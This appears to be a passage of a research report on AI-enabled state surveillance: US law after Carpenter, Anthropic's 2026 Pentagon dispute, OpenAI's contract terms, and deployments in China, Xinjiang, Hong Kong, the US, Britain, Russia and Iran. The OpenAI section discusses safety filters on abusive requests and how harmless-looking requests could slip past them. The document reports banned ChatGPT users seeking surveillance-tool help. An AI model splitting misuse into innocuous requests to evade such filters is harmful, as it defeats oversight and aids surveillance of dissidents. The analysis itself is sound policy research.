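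Patel describes the third-party doctrine too broadly, as removing Fourth Amendment protection from any data people share with their bank, phone carrier, internet provider or email provider. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court limited the doctrine for location records.

The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location data about Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of robberies, with almost 13,000 location points, or about 100 a day. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant. It reasoned that people don't really volunteer this information, because a phone produces it automatically and modern life is difficult without one. But the Court called its decision narrow. It left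 *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and did not question ordinary security cameras or consider collection for national security.

*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over, but data brokers sell such records willingly. Federal law generally stops phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't stop a weather app from selling its users' locations to a broker, who can then sell them to an agency. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases.

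| How the government gets the data | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a company to hand over business records | Bank statements, numbers dialled | No Fourth Amendment warrant, though statutes usually require a subpoena or court order |
| Ordering a phone company to hand over a week or more of location data | Carpenter's 127 days | Generally a warrant |
| Buying from a broker | Locations collected by apps | *Carpenter* didn't address it, and agencies have bought data without a warrant |
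| Reading what anyone can see | Public social media posts | Generally no warrant |

Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes a statement by Amodei that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Members of both parties have tried to stop the purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

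Courts might extend *Carpenter* as governments link more surveillance systems. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on it to rule against Baltimore's police, whose planes had photographed most of the city for hours a day. The court reasoned that the pictures let officers reconstruct people's movements over time. The same reasoning could apply to thousands of linked street cameras. That possibility makes Amodei's suggestion that a government could constitutionally record every public conversation less certain.

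### Anthropic's red line

If the law permits much of this, the remaining obstacles are public disapproval and resistance from the companies that supply the AI. Both were tested in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. If officials had broken the agreement in secret,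 Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave it until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

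Anthropic refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

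The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for refusing Anthropic's terms. Patel, who later joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, says he would probably have rejected the deal himself. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk decided Congress hadn't authorised a war. A lawyer quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company can always decline the business. This is a good argument for finding another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to stop Anthropic from doing business with every military contractor.

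### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

| Court | Law | First ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252, on military procurement | March: paused the government's measures | 27 August: struck down the designation |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | April: refused to pause the designation | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

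Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her March ruling, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she had noted that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude it "could just stop using" it. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

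The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more deference. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but the worry has some basis because a model's training can make it refuse a request. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that would apply equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

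Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, particularly for hostile states, and not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

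On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing that month.

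Both courts considered whether the government could punish Anthropic, and neither ruled on whether the Pentagon could use AI to monitor Americans. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't oblige it to accept the company's red lines. A European company would have even less to appeal to, only its contract, because the EU's AI Act, as Constantin points out, excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

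### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Barak's post on Windows on Theory, both sides understood that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data about Americans. The company wouldn't work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for now, and promised to announce any change. The agreement didn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it didn't cover the FBI or the immigration authorities, which would carry out most of the surveillance in Ball's scenario.

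Axios reported that the deal did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data. Barak was describing a shared understanding rather than quoting a clause, so both accounts may be accurate. If they are, the protection depends on whether the Pentagon continues to share OpenAI's understanding of the deal.

Barak trusts technical safeguards more than contract language. OpenAI can build its own safety systems into the service and place its engineers alongside the users. He argues that these systems needn't be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests. If a filter independently caught just 1 percent of abusive requests, a campaign of 1,000 of them would go undetected about once in 23,000 tries.

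The weakness is that individual requests may look harmless. A request to describe a camera frame looks the same whether the user wants to find a lost child or a dissident, so a filter could miss all 1,000 requests for the same reason. Barak himself gives a similar example. If AI agents replaced the tax service's staff, its leaders could order audits of their political enemies, and an agent handling one audit might have no way to know why that person was chosen.

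### Whether refusing makes a difference

By September, according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A presidential memo in June had also barred suppliers of models the military depends on from disabling or modifying them without the government's approval. So the refusal disrupted the Pentagon's work for about six months, while Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies will have noticed that the dispute hurt Anthropic more than the Pentagon. As Patel points out, a president can also put pressure on an AI company through power-plant permits, competition law and its business partners' government contracts.

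The government didn't cut Anthropic off completely. According to news reports in April, the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. A supplier evidently keeps some bargaining power, but only while its product is better than its rivals'.

Patel objects that a supplier's refusal would soon be irrelevant because a government can wait for open models. He expects models that can enable mass surveillance to be freely available by late 2027, and certainly by 2028, although the open model in his camera estimate could already do the simplest work. Refusal by the leading companies can therefore delay only the harder tasks, such as working out who secretly leads a movement, and only until open models can do those too.

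He still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse. He argues that once the technology is available, the main protection left is the public expectation that "this is not something we do here", and that a company strengthens this expectation by accepting heavy losses to defend it. Some evidence suggests the expectation survived. The Pentagon insisted that mass surveillance was already illegal, and OpenAI publicly promised not to assist with it. In the Washington court, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief there for the government.

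An expectation is easy to evade when nobody has agreed what it covers. Patel doubts that any government will describe its programme as mass surveillance, and the NSA used a different term for collecting every American's phone records. A law requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data would be harder to evade. It would work whichever model an agency used, because even a free model can't analyse records the agency doesn't have.

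## What governments have deployed by the end of 2026

Governments usually announce surveillance cameras when they buy them. Afterwards some cameras break, some record only to a local disk, and some feed a control room where nobody is watching. To judge how closely a state watches people, you also need to know how many cameras work, how many feed a shared system, and how much of the footage software analyses. Suppose a country announces 600 million cameras, 80 percent of them work, half of the working cameras feed a police platform, and AI analyses the footage from a quarter of those. AI would then be analysing footage from 60 million cameras for the police.

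Those percentages are invented, because no government publishes the real ones. Researchers have to estimate the real figures from procurement notices, leaks and court cases, which show more about what officials wanted to buy than about how well the technology works.

### Where the 600 million comes from

The figure of 600 million cameras in China began as a forecast. The research firm IHS Markit estimated that the country had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016 and expected 626 million by 2020, according to Hersey (2017), in *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years*. The South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?* (2019) repeated the projection and put the government's share of sales in China's video surveillance industry at 47.6 percent. If camera ownership roughly matches spending, about half of the cameras did not belong to the government.

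An estimate of all the surveillance cameras in China has been repeated as a count of police cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites an estimate that Skynet, a national video surveillance programme, has 600 million cameras. The technology site Comparitech puts Skynet at 700 million, or almost one for every two people. But in 2017 a magazine of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said that Skynet had 20 million. To reach 600 million, Skynet would have had to grow thirtyfold and absorb nearly every private camera in the country. The report notes that China has no comprehensive official statistics, and that outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions.

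IHS Markit later estimated that China had 349 million cameras in 2018, or one for every 4.1 people. The United States had almost as many per person, with 70 million cameras, or one for every 4.6 people, according to CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*. But businesses run most of the American cameras, and the police usually have to ask for the footage. The American figure for 2018 makes Patel's assumption of 100 million cameras in 2026 look reasonable.

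Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many of its cameras can recognise faces, and the government itself may not know. The best figures are local. Fortune (2020) reported research by the online magazine ChinaFile, which found that officials in Xiqiao, a southern city of roughly 300,000 people, had put up over 1,400 video cameras since 2006, plus more than 300 that could recognise faces. That is about one official camera for every 176 residents and one facial recognition camera for every 1,000, far fewer than one camera for every 4.1 people.

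Software can search for faces in footage from any ordinary camera whose pictures are sharp enough, so even a perfect count of facial recognition cameras would be misleading. A city can add facial recognition to thousands of existing cameras overnight, as Hong Kong did in November 2026.

### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and "full coverage"

China's Skynet programme began in 2011 and put cameras in major public gathering places. A later programme, Sharp Eyes, aimed to extend video surveillance to all of the country's "key public spaces". ChinaFile found that by 2020 governments had spent more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) on Sharp Eyes over five years, and that at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total, had bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone.

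Beijing announced in 2015 that it had reached 100 percent camera coverage, but each local government decides what the percentage means. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, which draws on about 76,000 procurement notices, gives the example of Shishan, a town in Guangdong province. Its officials wanted "30 percent coverage" of key public spaces, which they calculated as 30 cameras per square kilometre, or about 9,900 in total. Full coverage would have meant 100 per square kilometre. Chicago's government had 50 per square kilometre in 2018, which would be 50 percent coverage by Shishan's definition.

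A well-placed camera also covers far more people. *China's expanding surveillance state* (The New York Times, 2022) reports, based on bidding documents, that Chinese police analyse how people behave so they can place facial recognition cameras where they will capture the most activity. Police in Fujian province estimated that they stored 2.5 billion facial images at any one time, about 60 for each resident. A collection that size can be used to reconstruct much of a person's routine, although it leaves out most of what they do in a day and nearly everything they do at home.

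### Linking the databases

A camera can identify a fugitive only if it is connected to a database that contains the fugitive's face, and for years many cameras weren't. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* explains that no single bureaucracy fully controls China's surveillance system. The Ministry of Public Security often leads, but national campaigns have overlapped, each involving its own set of local agencies. When Chik reported the findings for the South China Morning Post in 2020, the system was still "highly fragmented".

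Shanghai's Pudong district has gone further than most with its "City Brain", launched in 2018, which tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. By 2021 it was receiving video from at least 290,000 cameras. The police evidently don't get all of this video, since a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared a little over 8,000 video channels with them. These figures imply a share of about 3 percent, but the true share may be higher because they are two years apart and the police also have cameras of their own.

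Where the links work, police can respond quickly. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Such newspapers don't report matches that lead to no arrest.

The clearest recent evidence of linking comes from an unsecured police dashboard. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes how a researcher known as NetAskari found it on the internet. The dashboard was a demonstration version of a system for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics, but it contained real data. It recorded visitors' train seats, imported photographs from face-scanning gates at ski resorts, logged petrol use, and diagrammed who knew whom based on how often cameras recorded people together. NetAskari found his own file,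 along with those of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021.

This proves that Chinese engineers can join such records and that at least one police force wanted them to, but not that the police in Zhangjiakou use the finished system every day or that other cities have one. It also concerns a few thousand foreigners, who are much easier to keep complete files on than 1.4 billion citizens.

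China's central government has started to compile a register of cameras in public places. The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) took effect on 1 April 2025, and the Beijing Public Security Bureau gave operators of existing systems until 1 July to register with the police. The requirement covers cameras in streets, shopping centres, schools, hospitals, stations and buses. Registration gives the police each camera's location and a contact, but not access to its video.

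### Old cameras with new software

Most of China's surveillance cameras date from the mid-2010s, and humid summers have damaged many of them. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a *Financial Times* investigation based on 12 tenders and on interviews, reports that the software had also become fragmented and had only limited AI. In 2024 the public security minister told police forces to upgrade and to move towards predicting trouble.

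The most important change is that police can now search footage by typing a description, where the older system needed a picture of the person. With the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The software can also raise an alert when a crowd forms or when somebody lingers by a bridge, a possible sign of a suicide attempt. Chips inside the camera do much of this processing, so the police don't have to send all the video to a data centre. This removes some of the costs that Patel's estimate left out, but only for buyers of the new cameras.

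Local governments are buying them cautiously. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about $757 each. New cameras cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some police forces keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that collect their footage. Budgets in the 12 tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties spent 10 million, the total would be 30 billion renminbi, a tenth of what analysts think the first generation of equipment cost.

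That first generation cost 300 billion renminbi, or about $31 per person, spread over years. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost $140 per person every year. China has built the world's largest surveillance network for a small fraction of that, yet some of its local governments still pay late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge told Olcott that it did so because of unpaid bills.

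So far the upgrades are concentrated in crowded city districts, including the areas around government buildings and military sites. AI that interprets whole scenes, rather than just matching faces or number plates, probably analyses only a small share of China's footage at the end of 2026. That share is rising. Many of the upgrades are made in server cabinets, so people walking past the cameras won't notice them.

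### Language models in the police station

In early 2025, police forces all over China announced that they were using DeepSeek, a family of language models from China that anyone can download. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said their system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. According to researchers at the University of Oxford, police in Yunnan used DeepSeek to build a model that predicts risks to public safety based on past incidents and the movement of people.

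The technology is less established than the announcements suggest. Cheung and Lau (2025) find in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that most police applications are still pilots and that officers mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. They also find that local police work remains "extraordinarily labor-intensive". Ryan and colleagues warn that some of what officials and vendors describe may be marketing, since both have a motive to exaggerate.

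Users' requests to ChatGPT are harder to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts the company banned. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records and warn officials when certain people were on their way. Another wanted project plans for a "probe" to scan Western social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built either tool.

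OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The operations aimed to silence critics at home and abroad, using thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and sometimes police visits. One report said that 300 operators had taken part in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and write posts. They had also tried the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

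Much of the work of the 300 operators in one province was harassment, which AI had only partly taken over by late 2025. That may explain why so many people were still needed, even if Schneier is right that AI ends the shortage of people to read and listen. The operators drove some critics to stop posting, but their videos attacking Japan's prime minister got four views at most.

Online censorship is more advanced. AI systems scan posts, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds, and Chinese technology giants sell such systems to smaller companies that the law requires to censor their users. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that the companies still needed people to make political and cultural judgements. This fits Yang's finding that censorship software works poorly on things people have learned not to say.

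China's surveillance software is weakest in the languages of the people the government watches most closely. DeepSeek and most other commercial models can't reliably analyse Uyghur or Tibetan, because the market is too small to give companies much reason to train models for those languages. The state is therefore paying for minority-language models, with the declared aim of monitoring text, video and audio. It has tested some of them, but how well they work isn't public.

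### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, the government came closer to total surveillance than any other on record. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that it treated many lawful acts as suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door.

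The *China Cables*, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

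The officers in Bostrom's scenario would have to separate real threats from false alarms, a step that officials in Xinjiang mostly skipped. A government willing to detain nearly everyone its software flags doesn't need accurate software, so false alarms limit detentions only where officials care about being wrong or run out of space to hold people.

Surveillance in Xinjiang needed a great deal of labour. In the year to mid-2017 the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs, and the government sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes, which were out of the cameras' view. Tracking was also less continuous than Xinjiang's reputation suggests. In 2019 a security researcher found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company, with records on more than 2.5 million people. It had logged about 6.7 million locations in 24 hours, many of them in Xinjiang, which is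 fewer than three per person. Other systems, particularly those tracking phones, would have added more.

Most of this evidence is from 2017 to 2019. Reporters who visited later saw fewer checkpoints, but they couldn't tell whether the government had relaxed its surveillance or made it less visible.

### Hong Kong switches on facial recognition

Police in Hong Kong, which has its own police force and laws, launched the SmartView camera programme in 2024 to fight crime. *District governance* (2025), an article from the government's news service, reported that they had installed more than 4,500 cameras by October 2025, and that these had helped detect over 480 cases and led to more than 840 arrests. In summer 2025, the security secretary said the city would add 5,000 to 7,000 cameras in each of the next two years and connect some cameras in public housing estates and railway stations to the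 network, according to TVB News' *Chris Tang said CCTV from Public Housing Estates and MTR* (2025).

On 16 November 2026 the police activated facial recognition across the network. They told the state-run *Global Times* that the system would also safeguard national security, which in Hong Kong covers a wide range of political activity. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that officers must review whatever the software flags and that the police may keep personal data for no more than six months. Both limits are the police's own rules. The system has been running for less than three weeks, so no record of errors or abuses exists yet.

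Hong Kong's step is a mild version of turnkey totalitarianism. One software update turned the cameras that residents accepted in 2024 to fight burglary into a system that can search for any face the police choose.

### Flock and the American licence-plate network

Flock Safety, a private company, runs the American system that most resembles a national tracking network. It rents cameras to police forces, shops and housing associations. Each camera photographs passing vehicles, and software reads the number plate and notes the make, colour and other details. By default, Flock deletes the records after 30 days. Police forces that share their cameras can usually search one another's. Officers can now search by describing a vehicle in ordinary words instead of typing a plate.

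In 2025 Flock said it served more than 5,000 communities and scanned vehicles over 20 billion times a month. With about 290 million vehicles on American roads, that averages a little over two sightings per vehicle per day. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained about 100 location points a day, so Flock tracks vehicles much less continuously. Two sightings a day can still reveal where someone works, or that they have crossed into another state.

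Few of the towns that joined Flock's network can have expected how widely it is linked. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. 404 Media also found that local police had run searches for immigration authorities, which had no contract with Flock. In August Illinois officials found that Flock had given the border agency access to data from cameras in the state. Illinois law forbids the use of such data for immigration enforcement, and the company paused its federal pilot programmes.

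Errors happen either because the camera misreads a plate or because an officer draws the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. In 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint because the software had misread a 2 as a 7. In 2025, a police sergeant in Colorado accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package, mainly because Flock cameras had recorded her car driving through the area. She had to clear her name by collecting footage and location records of her own, which would have been harder for someone with fewer devices.

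Towns then began to cancel their Flock camera contracts. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, records these cancellations in its *Flock Termination Tracker*. By late August 2026 it had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them that month, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Chemello's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (2026) reported that the trend continued into the autumn. On The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle said of the cameras that "the entire political spectrum hates these".

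Flock's cameras sometimes stay up after a contract is cancelled. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have unplugged or taken down the cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. In Evanston, Illinois, the company removed cameras in 2025 and then put them back without permission, so the city covered them up.

These cancellations are the best evidence so far that democracies can disconnect a linked surveillance system after building it. But the 214 communities are about 4 percent of those Flock said it served in 2025, and a driver who leaves a town without cameras will usually pass some in the next one. The cancellations also do not affect the records that federal agencies buy elsewhere.

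### A private camera network in New Orleans

In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had relied on live facial recognition for two years, apparently the first American police force known to do so on a large scale. The cameras belonged to Project NOLA, a local non-profit. More than 200 of them scanned passers-by for faces on a watchlist compiled by the non-profit, and sent an alert to officers' phones when the software found a match. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

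A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for specific suspects in serious crimes, and required them to report each use to the council. The automatic alerts were not limited to such searches, and police did not report them to the council. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, while the *Post* was investigating, but Project NOLA kept its cameras running. City politicians then debated whether to legalize the alerts.

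New Orleans had about one facial recognition camera for every 1,800 residents, compared with one for every 1,000 in Xiqiao, China, a few years earlier. Most New Orleans council members didn't know their city had so many.

Nobody can calculate how often the alerts were wrong, because the police didn't report them. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, which borders New Orleans, after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a thief on a shop's video. He spent almost a week in jail, and said he had never been to Louisiana.

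### What immigration authorities can see

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has the widest set of surveillance tools of any American police agency. It buys access to Webloc, a product that tracks phones through location data from ordinary apps. According to 404 Media, Webloc draws on data from hundreds of millions of phones, and an analyst can outline an area on a map, see which phones were there and follow them to their owners' homes.

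ICE also pays Palantir, a data analysis company, to combine records. In April 2025 it gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. Another Palantir tool, which 404 Media described in January 2026, marks possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each, and scores how likely the person is to live at the address shown.

Governments have found it harder to link records than to buy them. In 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people, but the IRS could match only about 47,000 of them. A federal judge then ruled that the IRS had probably broken the law by sharing those addresses, and the IRS later admitted that it had disclosed some by mistake. Most of the records in this case could not be matched, whereas Amodei's scenario assumes that a government's own files can be linked once AI can read them.

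ICE officers photograph people on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares each face with about 200 million images. Illinois said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. A court case revealed that officers scanned a woman in Oregon twice and the app gave two different names, both wrong. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE had told members of Congress that it treated a match as definitive proof of a person's status, even when a birth certificate contradicted it.

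The sensors collect data on nearly everyone with a phone or a car, but ICE analyses the data mainly to find people it wants to deport. A citizen who attends a protest could appear in the same databases, and only the agency's priorities and the courts would stop an analyst from looking up that person.

### Britain, Russia and Iran

Britain publishes the best figures on live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police sent out its camera vans 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces, equivalent to scanning each of the city's roughly nine million residents once every three years. The software raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, and officers made 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people it misidentified were black. The government has since announced that it will increase the number of vans in England and Wales from ten to 50.

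One false alert for every 310,000 faces is a very good result, and it would become a problem only at the scale of total surveillance. If cameras scanned every Londoner 20 times a day against a watchlist like the Met's, with roughly 16,000 people on it, the same rate would produce about 580 false alerts daily. To record everybody's movements, the software would have to compare each face with nine million others. If false alerts grew in proportion to the list, there would be more than 300,000 a day.

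British police cameras record more than 60 million number plates a day, or roughly one and a half sightings per vehicle, and the police keep the records in a national database for up to a year. The system tracks vehicles about as continuously as Flock's and stores the records much longer, but it has caused far less public argument.

Moscow has more than 200,000 cameras, many of which feed facial recognition software. In 2019 police used the technology to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a cardboard figure of an arrested protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his rights, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court's judgments. The same year, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Officers stopped some of them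 in the metro on their way to a demonstration.

Police have also jailed an innocent man because of the software. In February 2023 they arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a scientist, after a program found a 55 percent resemblance between his face and a sketch of a murderer, drawn with a witness's help some twenty years earlier. Investigators relied heavily on this weak evidence, and Tsvetkov spent about ten months in custody even though colleagues testified that he had been on an expedition at the time of the killings.

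Iran uses people to make up for a shortage of sensors. UN investigators reported in March 2025 on Nazer, an app that lets police and approved members of the public report a woman with uncovered hair in a car, taxi or ambulance. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the vehicle's owner gets a warning by text message. The police can impound the car if it happens again. The investigators also found facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university and drones over public places. Like the Stasi, the app relies on informers, but it doesn't require meetings or paperwork. It records only one offence, and only when a user chooses to report it.

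### What secrecy leaves unknown

ChinaFile and the *Times* could study Chinese procurement because the law requires agencies to publish bids, but officials often take them down quickly. A notice also shows only that an agency wanted the equipment. Researchers don't know how many of China's cameras still work or how many searches the police run on them, and they know almost nothing about surveillance in Xinjiang since the leaks of 2017 to 2019.

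OpenAI's reports cover only people who used ChatGPT, and the operators OpenAI caught were doing much of their monitoring with models on their own computers. More careful officials would leave no trace with an American company. Outsiders can't rule out that a Chinese ministry already runs the kind of search across millions of conversations that Schneier describes. Local police probably don't, given their spending and staffing.

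Americans know about surveillance in New Orleans and by ICE because journalists, courts and state officials forced its disclosure, two years late in the case of New Orleans. Intelligence agencies are harder to scrutinize and can hold far more data than any police force, so the table's rating for the United States is the one most likely to be too low. Russia and Iran release almost nothing about errors, and the cases that become public are probably a small fraction of the total.

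The ratings are rough judgements against the definition of total surveillance, so even "high" means well short of watching everyone all the time. Xinjiang comes closest to the scenarios, mostly because of how its authorities respond to what they detect. Britain is the furthest from them, although it probably senses and analyses more than Iran, because its police look for people already on a list and have to defend an arrest in court. Iranian police act on much weaker evidence.

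| Place | Coverage | Continuity | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2017–19 | High, including visits to homes | Medium | Medium, with crude rules and many false alarms | Very high |
| Rest of mainland China | High in city streets, low in homes | Medium | Low to medium, and rising | High for people already on a list |
| Hong Kong | Medium in busy public places | Medium | Facial recognition since November 2026, results unknown | High |
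| United States | High for phones and cars, patchy for faces | Medium for phones, low for cars | Medium when someone runs a search, otherwise low | Uneven, highest in immigration cases |
| Britain | High for cars, low for faces | Low | High for faces during deployments, otherwise low | Medium, and limited by courts |
| Russia (Moscow) | High in streets and the metro | Medium | Medium | High for known activists |
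| Iran | Low to medium | Low | Low | Harsh but unreliable |

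## How dated predictions have turned out

By the end of 2026, governments had installed a great many cameras and begun to analyse some of the footage with AI. It is hard to say whether this is more or less surveillance than people expected, because few of them wrote down predictions that can be checked.

You need a date, a measurable quantity and a source that would settle it to score a surveillance prediction. For example, anyone could check a prediction that London's Metropolitan Police will scan more than 10 million faces in the year to September 2028, because the force publishes the figure, which was about 3.1 million in the year to September 2025.

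Most scenarios make no claim that can be checked by a particular date. Bostrom and van der Merwe, for example, wrote that a High-tech Panopticon could soon become technically feasible. "Soon" gives no deadline, and the only sure way to prove that such a system is feasible would be to build it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which gives its predictions a rough deadline of early 2023. Brundage and colleagues expected states to automate the processing of images and sound and to use the results to suppress dissent. States did so, but police in Xinjiang were already detaining people flagged by software in 2017, before the report came out. The report also gave no number of countries, arrests or people watched, so its prediction would have been right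 whether few or many countries adopted the practice.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus should do better, because their questions have deadlines and rules for deciding the answer. But Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the rules. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much the rules matter. In March 2026, according to Dwarkesh Patel, prediction markets gave an 81 percent chance that the government would backtrack on declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Since then, one court has struck down the designation under one law, and another has upheld it under a different one. Whether 81 percent was a good forecast depends on the deadline and on whether a court ruling counts as backtracking.

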